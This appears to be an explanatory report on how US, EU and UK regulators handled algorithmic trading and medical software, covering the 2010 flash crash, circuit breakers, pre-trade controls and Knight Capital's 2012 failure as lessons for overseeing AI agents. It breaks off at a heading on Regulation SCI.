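# How financial and medical-device regulators adapted to algorithmic trading and medical software, and what that predicts for AI agents

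## Two kinds of regulator and how to judge whether they adapted

Securities trading and medicine both automated important decisions under existing regulators. On stock and futures markets, computer programs choose the price, size and timing of orders that traders once chose by hand. In hospitals, programs read scans and flag suspected disease. Lawmakers left both kinds of software to the existing sectoral regulators (public bodies that each oversee one industry) instead of setting up new agencies, and those regulators had to stretch laws written for human brokers and physical instruments. Both cases raise the question of whether oversight kept up. The same question now arises for AI agents (AI systems that take actions towards a goal over several steps with limited human direction), since many of the fields they are entering have their own regulators.

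Writers on law and technology tend to expect regulators to fall behind. Kaal (2016), in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, describes a "pacing problem", in which innovation speeds up while US agencies' regulatory processes slow down. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* treats law's lag behind technology as a classic pattern. But a regulator may quickly write a rule that misses most of the activity, or take longer to write a broad one that firms ignore. Judging whether regulators adapted therefore takes more than one measure, as well as some knowledge of what each regulator has the legal power to do.

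### Trading: license the firm, then watch its conduct

Two federal agencies split oversight of most US financial markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934 after the crash of 1929, oversees stocks and bonds and the exchanges and brokers that handle them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), founded in 1974, oversees most derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or the level of a stock index.

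Both agencies start with a licence or registration. Labonte (2023) explains in *Who Regulates Whom?*, a survey written for Congress, that a firm, person or market needs credentials from the right regulator for most financial activities. A holder who breaks the conditions of those credentials risks fines, loss of the licence or criminal charges. Once a bank is licensed, its supervisors monitor it continuously and can step in when it takes excessive risks. Securities regulators more often investigate complaints and allegations after the event, and the SEC generally has no authority to limit the risks market participants take.

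Financial regulators license the firm or the trading venue, and regulate its software through that licence. A licensed broker can replace its trading program overnight without submitting the new one to the SEC for approval. The rules that apply to the program depend largely on who owns it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) notes that jurisdiction over financial institutions typically follows a firm's type of charter rather than its function, so two firms doing much the same thing can answer to different regulators under different rules.

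The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a body outside government, does much of the everyday supervision of brokers. Under the SEC's supervision, it examines brokers and dealers and writes and enforces the rules they must follow. In its *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026), FINRA describes itself as a private, not-for-profit membership organisation funded primarily by fees, including regulatory fees from its member firms. Its board includes both industry and public governors. FINRA says its closeness to the industry lets it adapt quickly to changing markets, but that closeness also invites the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interest.

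In the European Union, many authorities apply one body of trading law, whose main text is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issues guidance, and national authorities supervise most firms from day to day. ESMA's (2026) non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors lists areas where their practices had diverged, including testing, outsourcing and pre-trade controls (automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market).

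The United Kingdom splits supervision by type of firm. According to The National Law Review's *PRA Publishes Policy and Supervisory Statements on Algorithmic Trading* (2018), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises most proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) shows most clearly how supervision of conduct works in practice. The FCA picked ten proprietary trading firms of different sizes and read each firm's latest self-assessment against the technical standard for algorithmic trading, and the supporting documents. It then requested data, met the firms and gave each one feedback. Its staff judged how well each firm managed its algorithms but did not approve the algorithms themselves.

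### Medical devices: review the product before sale

Device law puts the main check earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted devices into about 1,700 generic types, each in one of three classes. According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the class depends on the device's intended use and the risk it poses to patients and users. The class largely determines what the maker must do before selling the device.

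Class I devices, such as manual toothbrushes, carry the lowest risk. They face only what the FDA's *Regulatory Controls* calls general controls, which include registering the maker, reporting adverse events and following good manufacturing practice. About 74% of class I devices are exempt from notifying the FDA before sale. Class II devices, such as clinical mercury thermometers, also face special controls, which can include performance standards or surveillance after sale. Most class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. Class III devices sustain life or carry a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury, and they need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

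A medical device of a type that nobody marketed before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 goes into class III automatically. If the device has low or moderate risk, its maker can ask the FDA to move it to a lower class through a de novo request. Even so, an unfamiliar device has to wait. The default in finance is close to the opposite, because a licensed firm can start using an unfamiliar trading program at once.

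The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) observes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. The weak point of this model is that it suits a scalpel better than software, which makers revise constantly.

European law also requires a check before sale, but independent organisations known as notified bodies carry it out. Devices fall into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and a notified body must assess all but the lower-risk products before the maker can affix the CE mark and sell them. Very few notified bodies had been designated when the current Medical Devices Regulation took effect in 2021, and the European Commission acknowledges in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that bottlenecks followed. By December 2025 there were 51, and the Commission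 was proposing to simplify the whole system. Eglovitch (2026), in *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*, reports that the Commission has since set uniform procedures and timelines for their work.

### What the main terms cover

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program sets at least some features of an order, such as its price, size or timing. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the broad definition in MiFID II covers trading even when a human intervenes, as long as the program determines something beyond where to send the order or how to process the trade afterwards. A common example is a pension fund using a program to split a purchase of half a million shares into small orders through the day, to avoid pushing up the price.

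High-frequency trading is a fast subset of algorithmic trading. The FCA's glossary definition of a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, taken from the European text, requires three things. The firm uses infrastructure built to cut delays, such as computers placed beside the exchange's own. Its system starts, generates, routes or executes individual orders without human intervention. The system also sends orders, quotes or cancellations at a high rate during the day. A firm that continuously offers to buy and sell the same share, and revises both prices many times a second, would meet all three conditions.

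Software as a medical device is software that has a medical purpose and is not part of a hardware device. The definition comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national regulators, and the FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* adopts it. One example is a program that lets a doctor view magnetic resonance images on a smartphone to make a diagnosis. The FDA's *What are examples of Software as a Medical Device?* excludes the program that drives an infusion pump's motor, because it is part of the pump, and also excludes software for scheduling visits.

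An AI-enabled device is a medical device with at least one software function that uses AI, whether the software stands alone or is part of a machine. Some mark possible tumours on mammograms for a radiologist to check. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to the Congressional Research Service.

An AI agent can do a wider range of tasks than any of these. If asked to arrange a trip, it might search for flights, compare hotels, pay for both and add the dates to a calendar, with the user stepping in only once or twice. The older definitions can still cover it. An agent that decides when to buy shares, and at what price, is doing algorithmic trading under MiFID II, however it was built. Device law depends on intended use, so an agent sold to diagnose skin cancer would be a medical device, while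 a general assistant that happens to answer a question about a mole may well not be.

### Lag, coverage and effect

Regulatory lag is the time from a problem becoming visible to a working rule that addresses it. In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti compares developments in trading technology with European reforms on a timeline. He finds that the law is consistently behind and that the gap is widest now, roughly a decade after the last major reform. Azzutti concedes that the method is somewhat simplistic. It measures lag from when a technology appears, but a technology that harms nobody may need no rule. Some delay can even be useful, because regulators know little about a technology while it is still emerging. The end date is also hard to choose. The EU adopted its Medical Devices Regulation in 2017 and first applied it in 2021, and transitional periods for some existing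 devices run to the end of 2028. The fairest end date is when a rule begins to bind most of the firms or products it was meant for.

Coverage is the share of the risky activity that a rule legally and practically reaches. It can have large gaps. The currency market turns over trillions of dollars a day, and Labonte points out that no US agency has regulatory authority over it. The PRA's *Algorithmic trading* (2018) applies its expectations to everything a supervised firm does with algorithms, including immediate ("spot") currency trades that are otherwise unregulated. The PRA can do this because it supervises the firm in whatever market the firm trades, but it has no such authority over traders it does not supervise.

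Coverage is hard to measure because it requires counting what falls outside the rules as well as what falls inside. Counts of AI-enabled devices authorised in the United States rose from 1,357 in December 2025 to over 1,600 by September 2026 (the latter figure is from Mesko (2026), *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*), but they don't measure how much medical AI is in use without authorisation. The FDA also warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that its list of authorised devices is not comprehensive, because staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications.

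Effect means whether harm or non-compliance fell. Compliance is much easier to observe than harm. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms in its review, and better self-assessments than in 2018. It also found that the firms varied significantly in how fully they complied, and some self-assessments omitted whole parts of the standard, such as IT outsourcing. The review is decent evidence about paperwork and controls at those ten firms, but it did not measure whether disorderly trading became rarer.

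The evidence on harm is even thinner for medical software. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI-enabled device authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been studied for outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde examined the devices, not the FDA's rules, but without outcome data it is very hard to tell whether review before sale keeps harmful software out. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that it is difficult to measure whether regulation changes behaviour and whether that change improves outcomes. Its counterexample is banking, where the international Basel accords turned the vague aim of safe banks into capital figures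 that an auditor can check.

A regulator can score well on lag and effect but poorly on coverage, as an invented example shows. Suppose that machines which dispense prescription medicines give a wrong dose in 40 of every million packets. Six months after newspapers report the problem, the pharmacy regulator requires every machine in a pharmacy to weigh each packet before releasing it. Errors in pharmacies fall to 10 per million. The lag is excellent, and so is the effect where the rule applies. But 70% of packets come from machines in supermarkets and care homes, which this regulator does not license. Coverage is therefore 30%, and the overall error rate falls only from 40 per million to 31. If the number of packets stayed steady, a regulator that took six years but reached every machine with the same effect would have prevented more errors in total from a little over eight years after the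 first reports.

Newspapers put pressure on the regulator to act in the invented case, whereas crises have usually done so in the history of US finance. Labonte observes that Congress and regulators have tended to add authority after failures in the markets and to trim it during booms. A gradual risk is harm that builds up through many small changes, with no single event that reveals it. Such a risk might test institutions differently because it may never give regulators the date, visible loss and public pressure to act that come with a crash such as that of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

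## Market-wide trading halts after the 2010 crash

US regulators adopted their first market-wide trading halts after the 1987 crash and redesigned them after the 2010 crash. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell 22.6%. Most trading still ran through the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), but some large investors already used computer programs that sold stock index futures as prices dropped. In October 1988 the SEC approved the first market-wide circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move beyond a set limit. All US stock trading would stop for one hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 250 points, and for two hours if it fell 400.

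Because those limits were set in points, they became tighter as the market rose. A 250-point fall meant a loss of about 12% in 1988 but only 4.5% by July 1996, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The SEC raised the limits to 350 and 550 points in 1997 and promised to work on procedures for reviewing them at least once a year. On 27 October 1997 the market hit both limits in one afternoon after falling about 7% in total, which the industry thought too small a fall to justify stopping trade. The SEC switched to percentages in 1998, with halts at falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. These percentages stayed the same for twelve years, while some exchanges cut their response times to less than a thousandth of a second.

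### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

CFTC and SEC staff released their joint report on the crash on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). According to the report's summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), investors were already nervous about Greek government debt before the crash. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. The value of waiting orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Each contract was then worth about $50,000.

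At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price and no schedule. For a sale of similar size some months earlier, the company had combined manual orders with programs that also took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

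The volume target created a feedback loop. If 50,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program's target for the next minute was 4,500 sales. If fast traders passed contracts back and forth and pushed volume to 100,000, the target rose to 9,000, even though no new long-term buyers had entered the market. The crash followed a similar pattern. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts sold early on, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. to reduce their holdings. In those same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and the E-mini lost about 3%. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded another 27,000 contracts, almost half of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, and the price fell a further 1.7%.

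At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard pauses trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would move the price outside a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then rose. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with the recovery of the stock market as well. The timing fits that claim, but CME Group was praising its own safeguard, and one pause is not enough to tell whether prices would have recovered without it.

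The pause also applied only to futures. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had programmed their systems to shut down after extreme price moves, and at about 2:45 p.m. many of these systems shut down together. People at some firms then had to judge whether the prices were real. Few genuine bids remained, so orders to sell at any price were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that nobody expected to use. Other shares traded at $100,000. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:00 p.m., and the Dow closed down 3.2%.

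That evening the exchanges cancelled every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last one before 2:40. Someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price was still bound by the trade. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in all. Schapiro, the SEC's chair at the time, told senators in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) that these trades involved 326 securities. About 70% of the securities that fell by at least 60% were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share.

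The existing market-wide halts did not trigger for two reasons. The Dow was down 9.16% at its low at 2:47 p.m., just short of the 10% limit. More importantly, Schapiro (2010) explained in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that under the 1998 rules, a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. did not halt trading; the index had to be down 20%. The exchanges also had no common rule for halting individual stocks after sharp moves, such as Procter & Gamble's fall of more than a third. The NYSE slowed trading in such stocks, but other exchanges could continue trading them. Schapiro reported disagreement over whether those slowdowns attracted buyers or just sent sellers to markets with fewer buyers.

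### The dispute over causes

The official explanation drew criticism at once. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quoted market participants who did not believe the mutual fund's sale had caused the crash. In *Crash Cart*, a statement made the day after the report's release, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". Researchers have since pointed to other possible factors, including a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps futures and share prices in line. Years later, US prosecutors charged a British trader with placing deceptive orders that day.

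*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence about high-frequency traders. It uses records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts behind each trade. Among more than 15,000 accounts, the researchers looked for those that bought and sold all day but held very little at any moment, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They chose these accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so that the crash could not affect the selection.

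The 16 accounts made up about 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and about 29% on 6 May. Their combined holdings never exceeded roughly 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The researchers compared, second by second, how those holdings moved with prices and found no significant change in the pattern as prices collapsed. A larger group of slower intermediaries behaved differently during the crash.

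So high-frequency traders do not seem to have turned against the market or withdrawn from it, at least in futures. But their ordinary trading did little to help. They tended to buy in the same seconds as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and because they held only a few thousand contracts, they would not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. A rule aimed at unusual conduct by high-frequency traders would have missed this, because they were trading as they normally did.

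The study is a limited test of the official account. Kirilenko and colleagues avoid drawing causal conclusions from their comparison because prices and holdings affect each other. They had also all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report's account of the futures market drew partly on an early version of their paper, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

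Regulators didn't need to settle what caused the crash before acting, because a trading halt works the same way whether a badly handled sale, a faulty program or a fraud started the fall. This is largely why they introduced the control so quickly.

### From a five-minute pause to price bands

Schapiro met the heads of the exchanges four days after the crash. The exchanges filed a proposal for a pilot on 18 May, and HousingWire reported that the SEC expected it to take effect as early as 11 June. If a stock moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it would pause on every US exchange for five minutes. The pilot first covered only S&P 500 stocks. In September, before the joint report came out, the SEC extended it to the broader Russell 1000 index and some ETFs.

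The pilot paused trading in a stock only after a trade at a bad price, so a single mistaken trade could halt a healthy stock. This happened within a week, when erroneous trades briefly doubled The Washington Post Company's share price. The exchanges and the SEC spent the next two years developing a replacement, "limit up-limit down", which blocks such trades before they happen.

Limit up-limit down sets a lower and an upper price for each stock throughout the day:

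- lower band = reference price × (1 − *p*)
- upper band = reference price × (1 + *p*)

The reference price is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. For stocks above $3, the percentage *p* is 5% for those in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 and 10% for most others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and many bands double in width near the close.

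An S&P 500 stock that has averaged $80 over the past five minutes has a reference price of $80 and bands at $76 and $84. If the average slips to $79.50, the reference price stays at $80 because the change is less than 1%. If the average falls to $79, the reference price drops to $79 and the bands become $75.05 and $82.95.

Suppose instead that a very large sell order arrives while the reference price is still $80. It uses up all the bids down to $76, and some shares remain for sale at that price with no buyers. No exchange may execute a trade below $76. The stock is now in a "limit state". If buyers take all the shares offered at $76 within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges, then reopens trading with an auction. If the auction produces a price of $74, that becomes the new reference price, with bands at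 $70.30 and $77.70.

The bands therefore slow a fall but don't limit how far the price can eventually drop. They also do little to slow a steady decline, since the reference price follows the market down. A stock that lost 1% every five minutes would be down more than 11% after an hour and might never reach its lower band.

The new index halts depend instead on the market's total fall that day. The S&P 500 replaced the Dow as the index used, and the limits are now 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops all US stock and stock option trading for 15 minutes, and each of these two halts can happen only once a day. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. A repeat of 6 May 2010 would trigger the 7% halt. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), by the exchange IEX, reports a consensus that a halt would have been better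 in 2010 too.

| Step | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| SEC approves five-minute pauses for S&P 500 stocks | 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| SEC extends them to the Russell 1000 and some ETFs | 10 September 2010 | 4 months |
| SEC approves price bands and new index limits | 31 May 2012 | 2 years 1 month |
| Both start operating, with bands for the largest stocks first | 8 April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
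| Bands cover nearly all listed stocks throughout the day | By mid-2014 | About 4 years |
| SEC makes the bands permanent | 11 April 2019 | 8 years 11 months |
| SEC makes the index halts permanent | 16 March 2022 | 11 years 10 months |

The lag after the crash depends heavily on which row of the table is used to measure it. The date the rules became permanent is the least useful, because the pilot rules bound everyone while they lasted. A fair figure is five weeks for the best-known stocks and about four years for the market as a whole. The smaller stocks covered last were often the ones with the fewest buyers.

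### August 2015 and March 2020

The bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the open. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 stocks and ETFs, with ETFs hit hardest. Professional traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many NYSE stocks opened late and some had paused, so traders could not easily value the holdings, and many stopped bidding. One large ETF that tracks the S&P 500 briefly lost about a quarter of its value while the index was down about 5%.

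The pauses may have made this worse. Once an ETF paused, traders could not buy it to close the gap between its price and the value of its basket. When its price rebounded from a very low level, it could hit the upper band and pause again before reaching a sensible price. We can't know what would have happened that morning without the bands, and some ETFs would surely have fallen a long way anyway. But the pattern suggests that stopping trade doesn't always give buyers time to gather. A pause helps only if buyers can use it to work out what the security is worth.

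The index halt did not trigger, partly because the published S&P 500 used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened, which made the fall look smaller than it was. The largest ETF tracking the index was down almost 8% at its low, beyond the 7% limit.

Exchanges then began waiting for the listing exchange to reopen a halted stock before resuming trading in it themselves. They also removed the extra-wide price bands that some stocks had near the open and close. That change took effect on 24 February 2020, as markets began to react to Covid-19.

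The index halts were first triggered under the new limits in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time all trading stopped for 15 minutes. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote at the SEC's request, three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, and the one on 16 March came one second after it.

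The halts worked well mechanically. All of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly, and all had reopened within 30 minutes of the end of each halt. About 5,000 option trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. CME staff learned of each halt on a conference call and had to stop related futures by hand. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded. CME later arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares to give investors a guide to prices.

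It is much less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group, whose advisers came from large trading and investment firms, concluded that they did, because price swings shrank after trading resumed. The SEC approved the permanent rule but called the evidence on volatility inconclusive, for two good reasons. US share prices normally swing most just after the open and then grow calmer, with or without a halt, and three of the four halts came so early that there was almost no earlier trading to compare. The SEC accepted that the halts had caused no apparent harm. The index fell further after all four, reaching 12.18% below the previous close on 16 March.

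Outside research is somewhat more favourable, though not uniformly. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose just after the market reopened, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges announced broadly positive findings from the same four halts in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, but the federation represents the exchanges that run the halts. According to Investment Executive, the federation's researchers also found that this gap widened.

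Halts have long raised worries about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell first and so bring it on. In 2016, after evidence of this from China, an advisory subcommittee recommended raising the fall that triggers a halt from 7% to 10%. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020, mainly because the index kept falling past 7% after trading resumed. This argument is weak because a magnet effect would show up in the minutes before a halt. The better evidence is that on 11 March the index fell as much as 6.07% and then recovered without reaching the limit, but that is only one day.

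The trading firm Optiver supports the halts, but its *Market-wide circuit breakers* points out that the coordinated rules do not apply before the open or in extended trading. Futures have their own overnight price limits, which they reached before three of the March halts. Because the rules reset each day, a market can also lose 6% a day for several days without a halt. After the US government announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell nearly 5% on 3 April 2025 and about 6% the next day without a halt.

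The control can also malfunction. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price bands triggered pauses in about 40 NYSE-listed stocks. Berkshire Hathaway shares worth more than $600,000 each appeared to trade at about $185, and the NYSE cancelled the trades.

### Halts in Europe

European law (MiFID II) requires each trading venue to be able to stop or restrict trading when the price of a share or other instrument moves sharply. Each venue sets its own limits and reports them to its national regulator. On the London Stock Exchange, for example, a large enough price move sends a share into a short auction. The European Union has no equivalent of the S&P 500 halt and no common price bands.

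A venue can fit its limits to the shares it lists, which is sensible when a continent has many separate exchanges. But a share can pause on one venue and keep trading on another, a problem US regulators met in 2010 with the NYSE's slowdowns. Separate limits also don't guarantee a halt when the whole market drops. On 2 May 2022 a bank trader's mistake in London helped push Sweden's main share index down by almost 8% within minutes. No halt stopped the whole market, and the index recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. In 2024 EU lawmakers told ESMA to draft common principles for how venues set their limits, but left the decision to halt with the venues.

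## Risk limits inside trading firms

Pre-trade controls apply inside the trading firm, before an order reaches the market, whereas a trading halt acts on orders that are already there. Regulators in the United States, the EU and the UK all require these controls but let each firm set nearly all the numbers in them.

### One order and its checks

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 500,000 shares at about $40 each, a purchase of $20 million. The broker's staff enter this "parent order", and a program cuts it into 500 "child orders" of 1,000 shares each to send out over the day. The thresholds in this example are invented, but European law requires each type of limit.

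The firm's system first checks the parent order against a maximum value, say $25 million, and a maximum volume, say one million shares. An employee who typed an extra zero would create an order for five million shares worth $200 million, which breaches both limits. Each child order must then pass a price collar, which rejects orders priced too far from the current market price. With a 3% collar and a market price of $40, the system rejects any buy order priced above $41.20.

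Two more limits restrict how often the program can act. A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations it can send in a given time, perhaps 50 a second. A repeated-execution throttle switches a strategy off after it has run a set number of times, and the strategy stays off until a member of staff turns it back on.

If a firm limits only the value of each child order, a broken program could send the same $40,000 order 10,000 times, and every copy would pass the check while the total reached $400 million. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore tells firms to limit the parent order as well, and to check the running total of child orders against it.

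An order that breaches a limit triggers either a hard block or a soft block. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block, usually set at a lower threshold, only shows a warning. If the broker set one at $15 million, the pension fund's order would trigger it and go ahead once the trader confirmed the size. Soft blocks are useful because many large orders are intentional, but a trader who sees dozens of warnings a day may stop reading them.

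The last resort is a kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. It can't reverse completed trades. Someone also has to decide to use it, often before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

### The Market Access Rule

Only brokers can be members of US stock exchanges. During the 2000s, many brokers let customers such as hedge funds trade under the brokers' identifying codes. Under "sponsored access", customers' orders went to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems, which saved time. Some brokers did not check these orders at all, a practice known as "unfiltered" or "naked" access. These brokers were legally responsible for the trades but could be unaware of them.

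The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (January 2010) proposed to end the practice. In its example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The proposal also listed real errors. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. In September 2008 a flood of mistaken orders from a single firm drove Google's share price down by as much as 93%. A year later Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange had sent Southwest alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the close.

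Exchanges and FINRA had responded mostly with advice. Nasdaq filed a binding rule on sponsored access in December 2008, but the SEC did not approve it until January 2010 (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2010), and it would have applied only to trading on Nasdaq.

The SEC adopted its own rule in November 2010, requiring brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. The controls must act before an order is sent, which rules out unfiltered access, and the broker must manage them rather than its customer. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify compliance annually.

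Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from 14 July 2011, a little under three years after the Google incident, and with the rest from 30 November. Regulators moved faster after the 2010 crash, introducing the first trading pauses in five weeks. But the SEC had proposed the broker rule more than three months before that crash, so small, scattered errors were enough to start the process, although the SEC cited the crash when it adopted the final version.

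### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after the rule took effect, it lost over $460 million because of a fault in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

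The code, called Power Peg, was part of the router that split parent orders into child orders. It originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight left Power Peg on its servers after 2003. In 2005 its staff moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, nothing stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete.

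In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new NYSE programme for small investors' orders. Knight's developers reused a software flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. In the new code, "yes" sent an order to the new programme. From 27 July a technician copied this code to Knight's servers in stages but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

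The programme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent 97 emails to Knight staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders that had the flag set to "yes" and continuously sent child orders for them, no matter how many shares Knight had already traded.

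Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because the flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each of the 212 orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

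Most of Knight's pre-trade controls checked orders before they reached the router, and none compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A price limit applied to child orders, but it exempted orders that Knight had received before the market opened and intended for the opening auction. All 212 orders were in that group.

Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit could not block orders because the firm had not connected it to the system that sent them. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

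The rule required an automatic capital limit, which would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average. At that pace, even a $500 million limit for the whole firm would have stopped the trading in less than four minutes.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. In March 2012, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, without certifying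 that its controls did comply. The SEC treated the wording as a drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed.

The rule's specific requirements cover orders, not software installation, so the SEC had to rely on the rule's general duty to manage risk when it faulted Knight over the missed server. But the rule did specifically require the capital limit, and Knight did not have a working one. The larger problem was an enforcement gap, the difference between what a rule requires and what regulators detect and correct. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since the rule's first day, yet it took its first action under the rule only after the firm's losses had made the breach obvious.

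In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, which had already pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The risk of bankruptcy should give any broker a strong reason to install good limits even without a rule, but Knight's managers evidently did not see the danger. An outside inspection of the router might have helped them see it, though a larger fine probably would not have.

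Regulators then began to oversee the people who write the software. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page lists 2015 guidance on supervising algorithmic trading and a later rule that requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with FINRA.

### Regulation SCI for exchanges

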